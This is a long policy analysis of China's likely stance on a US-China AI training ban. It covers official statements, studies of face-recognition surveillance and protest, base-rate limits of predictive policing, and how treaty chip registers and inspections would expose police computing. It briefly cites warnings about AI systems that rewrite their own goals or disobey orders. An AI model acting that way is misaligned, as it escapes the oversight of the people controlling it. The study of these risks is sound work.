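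The American account goes further. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the Chinese account.

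Bessent's claim is plausible because Beijing had accepted something similar before, though he had a reason to make the trip sound productive. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months beforehand. Both understandings concern how armed forces use AI, and neither would stop anyone from training a more capable model.

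Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could have cited that remark as evidence that American talk of safety was really about staying ahead.

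### State media and state advisers

State media had made that accusation openly in September. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argues that the companies want to keep dominating the market, since they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. The newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so these articles are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreign readers to hear than of what persuades its leaders.

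The suspicion also had some basis in Amodei's essay. He wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and still supported export controls on advanced chips, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

The most direct rejection of a slowdown came from state advisers at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Amodei and Altman had just published essays saying that their companies had slowed their internal work. According to Faisal, Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, replied that "development is paramount". The *South China Morning Post* reported the remark, and Kanchwala (2026) summarises its report in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic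 & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao opposed holding AI back over any single worry and wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy.

As his one exception, Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Like the limits Fang Binxing had proposed two weeks earlier, this sets no ceiling on training. A strict regulator could use it to stop some of the most advanced work, but someone would first have to recognise that a system was dangerous. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

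Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. This comparison allows for more restraint than his remarks about market forces suggest. Aviation regulators refuse to certify aircraft that have not passed their tests, and they ground whole fleets after a crash. An AI regulator with the same powers would act on one model at a time, but could halt each for years.

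None of these speakers was announcing government policy. Kanchwala's headline calls them "Chinese leaders", but International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) more accurately calls them experts. Gao also runs a large laboratory, which gives him a professional interest in development. The state news agency's story on the forum, 谢's *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026), quotes speeches about legal frameworks and university cooperation but does not mention Gao. The agency would probably have carried his remark if Beijing had wanted it as its official answer.

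### Outside analysts

In September, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap with American models. Su said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. "Core sovereignty capability" is Su's interpretation, not Chinese policy language, and the objection Su describes is to a pause on American terms.

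Other analysts saw more room for agreement. The researcher Gabriel Wagner thought Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assume. China had just published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models, and self-improving AI. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, observed that in 2026 Chinese regulators had shifted their attention from the content AI generates to the actions it takes. But she thought neither government was prepared for a real loss of control.

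China's domestic policy is better evidence of its priorities than any of these statements, because it costs money. The latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for development, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Chinese diplomacy has a similar emphasis. In July China hosted an APEC forum on AI in Chengdu. The forum's closing statement, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026), praises market-oriented and innovation-driven policies and encourages secure development and the sharing of good practice.

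### An unequal slowdown and an equal treaty

Guo, Gao and Su were responding to proposals very different from the draft agreement. In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to slow down while the United States kept its lead and its export controls. The draft agreement would apply the same training limits to the United States and China and give each a veto over exceptions. A Chinese official could reject Amodei's plan as unfair and still accept the draft agreement.

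Equal limits might not satisfy Beijing, because a freeze could still preserve the American lead. Beijing might ask for something in return, such as an end to chip controls or access to American models. The 2026 replies don't show what terms it would accept, because no American official was offering a deal.

Trump opposed a slowdown as much as Beijing did. On the day of Guo's reply, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). That week he also called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax". Xi could therefore ask for safeguards in Washington and Shenzhen with little risk that Trump would respond by proposing binding limits on both countries.

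An equal offer would test this view properly. It would remove much of the complaint about American motives, although Beijing would still have to give up some growth. Factors that were too small to matter in 2026, including the police tools that a ban would withhold, might then affect the decision.

### What silence about surveillance shows

A government that feared losing its surveillance tools would have good reasons not to say so. Admitting it would attract criticism abroad and reveal to the other side what China would make concessions to protect. Arguments about development and fairness win sympathy from other countries, especially those that also feel shut out of advanced technology.

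The silence is weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 per cent estimate that surveillance weighs heavily with Beijing, and that officials would mention it publicly 5 per cent of the time if it did and never if it did not. After hearing nothing, the observer should lower the estimate to about 49 per cent. If officials would mention it 20 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to 44 per cent. Ten more press briefings without a mention would add little, because the same instructions probably govern all of them.

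However, Beijing is quite open about police AI at home. The State Council's AI Plus plan lists public security among its aims, and *Beijing Review* advertises patrol robots and fraud warnings to foreign readers. Officials could have complained that a slowdown would make it harder to catch fraudsters or find missing pensioners, and few foreigners would have found that sinister. They did not, and their silence is slightly stronger evidence for this view than silence about a secret programme would be.

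But the security services had little at stake. Amodei wanted companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly, which would not have removed any cameras or censorship filters. Even if the services had no objection in September, they might have a serious one to a binding treaty.

General language can also protect surveillance without naming it. The *Qiushi* article called for each country to choose its own form of AI regulation, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security too far, and Su used the word "sovereignty." Any of these would help a diplomat who wanted to keep police systems out of a treaty, but would be just as useful to one who cared only about factories.

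### Where the security services' influence might be visible

The membership of China's negotiating teams would be better evidence of its priorities than its speeches. According to Kanchwala, the *South China Morning Post* looked for signs of a follow-up meeting on AI between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen and found none. Both men are best known for handling trade and finance, which fits the view that economics comes first. But the head of a delegation does not necessarily write its instructions, and a ministry can object to a draft without sending anyone to the talks.

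More is known about the earlier Chinese delegation to the two governments' first talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. A foreign ministry official led it, and the ministry's public list of participating agencies included the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, the country's chief internet censor. The list did not include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, or the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service, so neither took part officially. The Cyberspace Administration also published the Chengdu statement on its website, which is consistent with a continuing role in AI diplomacy, though it may simply post documents on its own subject.

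For the new incident channel, Gong wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. If China asked to exclude systems that the police or intelligence services run, or made a security ministry its point of contact, that would be direct evidence of the security agencies' influence. According to Kanchwala, the status of both the channel and the dialogue was unclear as of early December.

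United Nations (UN) texts offer limited and mixed evidence. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to develop AI. It covers only non-military uses, so it exempts armies but not police forces. Because the resolution is not binding, Beijing had no need to seek an exemption for the police.

The UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is a more revealing case. During the negotiations, China proposed criminalising the spread of false information that causes serious social disorder. The final text omitted the proposal. Its wording resembles the Party's domestic concern with rumours and unrest, so internal security priorities can evidently influence Chinese negotiators. But cybercrime is a police matter in every country, and China was seeking a wider power rather than protection from a limit.

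If China asked during talks on a frontier ban to add public security to the draft agreement's exceptions, which include self-driving vehicles and medical technology, that would be the clearest sign that its security services had a say in its position. It would also suggest that Beijing was willing to sign if it got the exception.

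## How much more control would stronger AI give?

China would have little reason to bargain for such an exception if better AI added little to the Party's control, because the security services would lose only some convenience under a ban. They would lose far more if better AI could stop protests they now fail to stop, or replace much of the workforce that surveillance still needs. The best evidence comes from face recognition in the 2010s, so it bears only indirectly on what a better language model would do.

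### The official crime figures

Recorded crime fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025, a drop Ji credits largely to AI, and it has fallen faster since. Criminal cases in the first half of 2026 were 16.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, and homicides were at their lowest on record, according to Xinhua's *China sees further gains in public safety as criminal cases fall* (2026).

These figures have no comparison group, and national totals can't show how far crime would have fallen without AI. A researcher could estimate that by comparing cities that bought a system early with similar cities that bought it late. The police were also doing much else at the same time. *今年前5个月刑事案件同比下降* (李 and 朱, 2026) mentions neighbourhood volunteers, the blocking of foreign calls, and a joint operation with the United States and the United Arab Emirates that broke up nine fraud centres in Dubai and caught 276 people.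 Police also decide which complaints to record as crimes, and officers may record fewer if their superiors judge them by the total.

AI most plausibly helped with fraud, because police use models to find people whom a fraudster is about to cheat. Telecom and online fraud cases fell by 15.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *公安部：上半年我国刑事案件、治安案件数量分别同比下降16.5%、11.3%，命案发案降至历史最低位*. Software may have chosen many of the people to warn, but police still had to warn 2.926 million people face to face in the same six months, or about 16,000 a day.

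### Face recognition and later unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) makes a much better comparison for protests. It tests whether police purchases of face recognition reduce unrest in China, and whether those purchases also help the companies that make the technology.

"AI-tocracy" uses 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. The researchers also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with public security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

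Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies. Purchases had barely increased before the unrest. This pattern makes it hard to measure how face recognition affects later unrest. Police buy the most AI where people protest the most, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protests.

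Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. They took 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked if weather that favours protest led to less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more AI.

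A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half, although cameras without the software made no difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no detectable effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random. A city that bought face recognition after a protest may also have recruited informants or paid off the protesters, and neither would appear in the contracts. The researchers accounted for police hiring and found almost the same result. Their simplest estimate is barely distinguishable from chance, but the result is clearer once they account for differences in population.

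The one-quarter reduction is also in the effect of weather on unrest, not in all unrest. In the simplest estimate, a prefecture with average weather and one standard deviation more AI had only about 0.15 fewer incidents every three months, compared with an average of 2.4. Face recognition seems to have mattered mainly when conditions favoured a protest. A police chief would still value that. *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, a summary by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that places with the technology were less likely to have unrest afterwards, from which readers might infer a larger effect. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

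The companies benefited too. In the two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, roughly five of them for commercial customers. It also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than a company that had won a non-police contract in a similar place. The researchers counted registered products and major upgrades, which measures how much companies produced but not how much the technology improved. They conclude that repression and innovation reinforced each other. A frontier ban would do little to break that cycle in face recognition, because face recognition models need so little training.

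The study's main limitation for judging a ban is that it compares places with different amounts of AI, rather than AI of different quality. The draft agreement would let police keep buying the kind of systems the study covers. The data also end before LLMs spread, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of how LLMs affect unrest. Ryan and colleagues show that Chinese agencies use LLMs, but not that the LLMs work. Purchases alone are weak evidence that they work because, as CSIS points out, local agencies that leave money unspent may get a smaller budget the next year, and surveillance equipment is a safe thing to spend it on.

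### Fourteen million false alarms

Face recognition helps police find someone they are already looking for. Predicting who will cause trouble is much harder. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that no improvement in AI will make such prediction work across a whole population. A predictive system gives each person a score, and officials must choose the score at which police act. If they set it low, police harass many harmless people, who may turn against the government, but if they set it high, real opponents escape notice. The paper calls this the calibration dilemma.

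Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the government, which would be 140,000 of China's 1.4 billion people, and that an AI system correctly classifies 99 per cent of the threats and 99 per cent of everyone else. The system would find almost all the threats, but it would also flag 1 per cent of the innocent, or about 14 million people, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right.

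| Accuracy on both groups | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 138,600 | 1,400 | 14 million | 1% |
| 99.9% | 139,860 | 140 | 1.4 million | 9% |
| 99.99% | 139,986 | 14 | 140,000 | 50% |
| 99.999% | 139,999 | 1 | 14,000 | 91% |

Because real threats are rare, a system has to be extremely accurate before most of its flags are right. In the table, half the flags are right at 99.99 per cent accuracy, and nearly all of them are at 99.999 per cent. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but the rarity of threats doesn't prevent anyone from building a system that accurate. Their conclusion holds only if something else keeps the error rate from falling that far.

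Police could also get a usable result by running a second check on everyone the first one flags. If the second check were also 99 per cent accurate, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 137,000 real threats and 140,000 innocent people would remain flagged, so about half the flags would be right. An LLM that reads the whole file of everyone flagged by a cruder system might provide such a check, but it would help much less if it relied on the same faulty records.

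Another way to reduce false alarms is to search fewer people. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that Chinese authorities keep between 7.3 and 12.7 million people on two watch lists. Suppose a list of 10 million included 100,000 of the 140,000 real threats. A 99 per cent accurate system would then flag 99,000 threats and 99,000 innocent people, but it would miss the 40,000 threats who were not on the list. Pei tells Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that Chinese surveillance has a similar weakness, because it watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones.

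Pei's figure also suggests that a system with 14 million false alarms might still be of some use to Beijing, since the state already watches nearly that many people, most of whom will presumably never threaten it. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan, a Stanford professor who studies Chinese politics, argues that Chinese officials will accept many false positives to avoid a single miss. Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A grid worker can make an extra visit to someone harmless, but the police cannot detain 14 million people.

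The table covers only one pass through the population. A system that reassessed everyone daily and made new mistakes each time would flag 140,000 innocent people a day even at 99.99 per cent accuracy, or more than 50 million false alarms a year.

### Health codes and bank depositors

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's Health Code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status on their phone during the Covid pandemic. The status could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public building or leave home. The system quarantined some people by mistake, with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. A 2020 Chinese news report traced some of these cases to errors in a mobile operator's location data.

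In 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' accounts after a corruption scandal, and depositors planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from making the journey.

Nationwide protests against the Covid controls followed in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced the largest relaxation of the controls since the pandemic began. The police still pursued some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call it "threshold whiplash" when officials tighten control until people rebel, then abruptly loosen it.

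These cases are better evidence about bad government than about the limits of AI. A colour code based on a person's location and test results needs little AI, and a better model would not have corrected the phone company's data. In Henan the code did what officials wanted. The harm to Beijing came later, when people learned that officials could use a health measure to stop a protest.

False alarms were also only one cause of the 2022 protests. The lockdowns confined people whose codes were correct, and the economy was suffering. Pan tells Truex that people protested because the controls had disrupted daily life for much of the population. If a system bothered only 1 per cent of people and the rest saw less street crime, she doubts that it would provoke a similar backlash. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, San Diego, adds that more accurate surveillance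 might cause less anger, which would make it stronger. Better AI could therefore help the Party a good deal by reducing the resentment that wrongful arrests cause.

### Is there a floor under the error rate?

If better AI cannot solve the calibration dilemma, the cause must be the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian point to two problems with it: people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort what they report.

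People who know what the police look for can wear masks, use code words or leave their phones at home. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. Stronger AI could overcome some of these tactics by working out new slang from its context or recognising people by the way they walk. But it can't recover information that nobody recorded, and someone who leaves a phone at home to attend a secret meeting looks much like someone who forgot it.

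Officials distort data in whatever way their superiors reward, hiding disputes when Beijing wants stability and exaggerating threats when it wants vigilance. Companies also overstate how well their products work. Better AI might reduce these distortions. If other departments shared their data, a model could check a township's report of a quiet month against hospital records, travel bookings and online complaints. Roberts thinks AI could make governments less dependent on people whose interests differ from theirs.

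People in repressive countries censor themselves, which leaves an AI system few examples of what it is supposed to catch. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested this problem with an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises, and that more data did not easily solve the problem. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang writes that more computing power would not be enough either.

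This is the best evidence for a floor, but the same research shows that Beijing can lower it. Yang also finds that the existence of free countries helps AI censor, and *The Authoritarian Data Problem* explains that repressive systems can use information in data from democracies. Chinese developers can train on foreign text in which people criticise the Party openly.

Predicting people is harder than censoring posts. A censor can judge a post as soon as it appears, but nobody knows whether a person will join a protest next month, often not even that person. Police also cannot easily check their predictions. If they detain someone as a precaution and no protest follows, they may credit the system with preventing one, and could then train the next version on their own past suspicions. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) argues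 that such self-reinforcing errors will be worse in authoritarian countries, where fewer people can openly point them out. However, it describes an earlier statement of this argument by the same writers as merely plausible.

Even the best model would therefore probably make well over one error in 10,000 when predicting who will become a dissident, although nobody has measured the lowest possible error rate. No comparable limit applies to recognising a known face or summarising a file. If this is right, a ban would make little difference to how well the security services predict dissent, because missing information limits them more than weak models do. It would hold them back more in work where the information already exists but they lack the people to use it.

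Some control does not depend on accuracy. People who believe the cameras see everything will be careful what they say even if the cameras are switched off. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this effect the "panopticon bluff" and expect it to weaken as people see the systems fail. Its size in China is uncertain, since Pei tells Cheung that most people are unaware of much of the surveillance around them. A ban would not end the bluff, because few people could tell whether a street camera was running a new model or one from 2025.

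### The people who do the watching

Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on people. In China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, he estimates from local government yearbooks that ordinary informants make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. This excludes the specialised informants whom the police recruit themselves. China has only about 2 million uniformed police. It would need 8.5 million secret police to match East Germany's rate.

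Most informants tell local officials about everyday life in their area. Only about 3 per cent of what they supply concerns people such as dissidents or members of banned religious groups. Pei found a rare breakdown of the specialised informants' work in a police gazette from Shaanxi province. About 10 per cent infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 per cent watched places such as stations and shopping malls, and the other half passed on whatever they heard.

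Watching one person closely takes a lot of labour. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign a team of five to a single target. Pei thinks the system copes because the watch lists cover slightly less than 1 per cent of the population. If an economic slump drove another 1 per cent, or 14 million people, to protest, the system could break down. Assigning five watchers to each of them would take 70 million people.

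Pei also doubts that technology saves money, whereas *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) predicts a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance. Pei points out that face recognition cameras stop working when they are dirty, that China is dusty, and that local governments, which pay about 85 per cent of the domestic security budget, are short of money. Most informants, by contrast, are unpaid.

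Pei's sources may overrepresent the role of people, because yearbooks record meetings, campaigns and recruitment, while the technical details are secret. Pei admits that outsiders know little about how the high-tech systems work. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, and that more of the new recruits went to desk jobs. So AI had already begun to replace some patrol work in the 2010s, even if it had not replaced informants.

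### What AI agents could take over

Existing models could do much of the reading. If each of 15.4 million informants sent in one 300-token report a week, five of the eight-chip servers described earlier could read them all. Each server processes about 1,600 tokens a second running DeepSeek-V3, and the five together would count as 6 H100-equivalents, well below the draft agreement's limit for undeclared hardware. The model might not be able to tell which reports mattered, but a human clerk with thousands to read would struggle too.

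The same servers could, in theory, raise the limit that Pei describes. If China added another 14 million people to its watch lists and a model read 20,000 tokens about each of them every week, the work would take about 290 servers, or one for every ten of the country's nearly 3,000 county-level districts. Beijing could do this under a ban, but it would still lack the officers to act on what the model found.

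Generative AI will also give the police more to read. Pan points out in the interview with Truex that the models that sort information also produce far more of it, so nobody knows whether governments will benefit overall. 张 reports that Chinese police handled more than 170 cases of online rumours made with AI tools in the first half of 2026. That is a small number for China, and it includes only cases that the police noticed and pursued.

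Better agents would make a larger difference to online informing. An agent could join thousands of private chat groups, pose as a sympathiser for months and report who was planning what. This is harder than reading reports, because the agent must maintain a consistent false identity and judge people well, and one odd remark could expose it. Stronger models would probably do it much better. Offline groups would be safer, since an underground church would notice if a new member never came in person. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Norwegian peace research institute PRIO, argues more generally that controlling the digital world has not given Beijing full control of what people do offline.

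Stronger AI would need robots to do the physical work of policing. According to Fundação FHC's *El estado de vigilancia impulsado por la IA de China* (2026), the Party wants a police force that needs few people and relies on drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. The English text, on the website of the German research institute DGAP, reports that LLMs are already taking over the command-centre work of directing officers. It also predicts that people will remain inventive and unpredictable, and that robots would probably not contain the unrest, however many there were, if the Party failed to deliver prosperity.

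Machines could also carry out orders that people might refuse. Dario Amodei, in an essay that Truex quotes, argues that autocrats depend on people to enforce their rule and that there are limits to how inhumane people will be. Machines that follow such orders would matter most in a crisis, when a government needs its police to act against very large crowds. AI might also have helped the government respond faster to the protests of November 2022. Pei tells Cheung that the protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and that Shanghai lost crucial hours waiting for instructions from Beijing. An AI system could have operated that weekend, but leaders who wouldn't let local officials act on their own might not let software do so either.

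A force of this kind is the largest gain in control that stronger AI could plausibly bring. It is also the gain a ban would most clearly prevent, because it needs both better models and better machines. Such a force would also make the Party depend on AI to obey orders in an emergency, and Fang Binxing and Qing Yuan both warn that advanced AI might not obey.

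## Would inspections expose the security state?

Inspections might be a greater burden on Beijing than the ban's limits on AI. The police could keep nearly all their current tools, but China would have to disclose where many of its AI chips are, let American inspectors into the buildings and show them what the chips were doing. Security agencies guard their secrets even when their equipment is ordinary, so they might object to a treaty even if it let them keep all their tools.

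### What China would have to declare

Under Article V of the draft agreement, each country has 120 days to give the coalition's technical body a register of its covered chip clusters, meaning those above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues want the register to show where each cluster is, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how the chips connect to one another. The country must update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before it transfers AI chips, wait for approval, and count broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

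Each country then gathers its clusters into declared sites. Inspectors must be able to reach these sites, so they might have to be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are.

Article VII provides for continuous checks inside those sites. The technical body can use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It can require operators to declare what their chips are running, and it can rerun some of that work to see whether the results match.

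### A provincial police cloud

Suppose a provincial police department has 350 H100-equivalents in its own data centre. About 300 search video, analysing one frame a minute from each of 500,000 cameras, and the other 50 run an LLM that summarises case files. Ordinary servers in the same building hold the face database, hotel and travel records, and reports from grid workers.

The department would have to declare the AI chips but not the ordinary servers or their contents. The draft doesn't require a country to name a cluster's owner, although the address might reveal who owns it.

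The serial numbers in the register could cause more trouble. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. American officials could compare the serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records to work out which dealers had supplied the police. The draft contains no amnesty for owners of smuggled chips, so China might ask for one before handing over a complete list.

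Consolidation would be a bigger change. Because the department has fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, its chips would have to move to a shared building, and the police would send their video and case files there over a network. Beijing could instead pool the chips of several police departments. If all 31 mainland provincial-level departments had the same equipment, a single national centre would hold 10,850 H100-equivalents. Leaders who want to monitor local police more closely might like that, but the provinces would lose custody of systems they had paid for.

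A single centre would also be easier to attack, and Scher and colleagues favour consolidation partly because it makes chips easier to disable. Article XII allows cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, against a country that is trying to build superintelligence, so Chinese generals could worry that the register would help other countries choose targets.

The department could not escape the rules by dividing its chips into 22 small clusters, because the draft forbids countries from breaking up clusters for that purpose. But a ministry that expected a treaty could buy small, separate clusters for its cities before the rules applied.

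### What an inspector could learn

An inspector who saw no images could still learn how large the surveillance system was, how fast it was growing and when the police used it most. If its computing load jumped every year just before 4 June, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, the inspector could probably infer that the police were increasing surveillance because of the anniversary.

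Rerunning the work would reveal much more. To repeat a video search, the checker needs the same model, frames and request. A request for "people unrolling a banner" shows what the police are looking for, and a question to the LLM might name a suspect or an informant. The technical body could choose other methods, and China would have good reason to insist that it do so.

| Part of the police cloud | What China must declare | What inspectors could learn |
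|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Location, type, number, serial numbers, connections | Size, growth and perhaps the supplier |
| Video search and LLM use | The workload, if the technical body requires it | Times of heavy use; requests and images if they rerun the work |
| LLM training above the Monitored Threshold | The run, in advance | All code and training data |
| LLM training below that threshold | No advance report | That training took place, if it used declared chips |
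| Databases on ordinary servers | Nothing | Very little |
| Separate city clusters below the size limit | Nothing | Nothing without a challenge inspection or a leak |

Watch lists and informants' reports would mostly stay hidden. Under Article V, countries should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated hardware, so that the chips are easier to check. This would move police databases out of the inspected buildings. A platform such as the IJOP in Xinjiang, which mainly combines records, could remain almost invisible to inspectors if it needed few AI chips.

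The inspections would do little for the people under surveillance, because inspectors would be looking for prohibited AI work. An inspector who found software that sorted faces by ethnicity would have no mandate to stop it or publish the finding.

### Case files as training data

The police would expose their files most if they retrained the LLM on a large scale. If a run exceeded the Monitored Threshold, the technical body would have access to all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would come to the site to approve the run.

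Suppose the department wanted to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 50 million case files of 2,000 tokens each. That run would be above the Monitored Threshold but within the limit for post-training. An inspector who spent one minute on each file would need 95 years of nonstop reading to get through them all. Inspectors would have to sample the files or search them with software. A search tool might let an American inspector check whether the police suspected a particular person of spying.

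The draft includes protections against exposing the security state. Officials supervise and log the inspectors' access. Inspectors review the material at the site or through an approved secure system. They may not take away data or storage devices, though they could still remember details such as a name. Scher and colleagues want to protect classified data, trade secrets and personal information.

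Other provisions weaken these protections. The technical body may ask for copies of the model, including the finished version, and LLMs can memorise parts of their training data, so a copy could reveal some of that data. Under Article X, the body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. But Article XIII denies governments access to models they did not train, so negotiators would have to decide which rule applied. Whatever they decided about the model, China should expect most of what the technical body learns to reach the United States.

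The police could avoid the problem by using fewer than about 11 million case files in each run, because they don't have to report runs that small. An American would see the files only if the police wanted a much larger run and Beijing agreed to request it.

### Lighter checks for sensitive sites

Article VII lets the technical body use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access at sites that matter to national security. Scher and colleagues mention intelligence agencies and armed forces. China would surely want the same treatment for its police, because the Party counts its own political security as part of national security.

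The United States would have reason to resist lighter checks at some sites, since a forbidden training run would be easier to hide there. Operators must switch off chips that the technical body cannot verify, so Beijing might have to choose between revealing more about a police cloud and losing the use of it.

### Challenge inspections and spies

Any country can request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. Once the Executive Council calls for one, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave it. Each inspector needs the host's approval, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need about 150 years to visit one site in each of China's nearly 3,000 county-level districts.

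China could also block any inspection on its territory, because the Council decides by consensus. A refusal would raise suspicion but would not break the agreement. Under the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, a simple majority of a 15-member council can approve an inspection, so China could not block one alone. This difference probably matters more to the security services than any of the training limits do.

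Small clusters are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals and concludes that, as clusters shrink, the search for hidden chips is the first to fail. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but the police cloud's chips would draw only about a quarter of a megawatt. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It could trace another 1.12 million to China but not to specific companies.

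The United States would have to look for such clusters with sales records, informants and hacking, which the draft encourages. Each country promises not to interfere with the others' "national technical means" of checking compliance, as long as these are consistent with international law. In Cold War treaties the phrase mainly meant satellites, but Scher and colleagues also include cyber and signals intelligence. Read broadly, the promise could bar Chinese counter-intelligence from blocking some American hacking.

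The draft also protects whistleblowers, including public officials. A police technician who reported a hidden cluster to the technical body could claim asylum abroad for their whole family, and China could not punish the disclosure. Chinese law allows a life sentence for passing state secrets to foreigners. The Ministry of State Security, whose job includes catching spies, would probably object more to these rules than to the register.

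### Checking chips without reading their contents

Better technology could remove some of the conflict. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as showing that chips are not part of a large training run while revealing as little as possible about what the chips are doing. For example, inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips without looking at any police video. This would hinder large training runs, which need chips to exchange a great deal of data, but separate groups could still run finished models with little contact.

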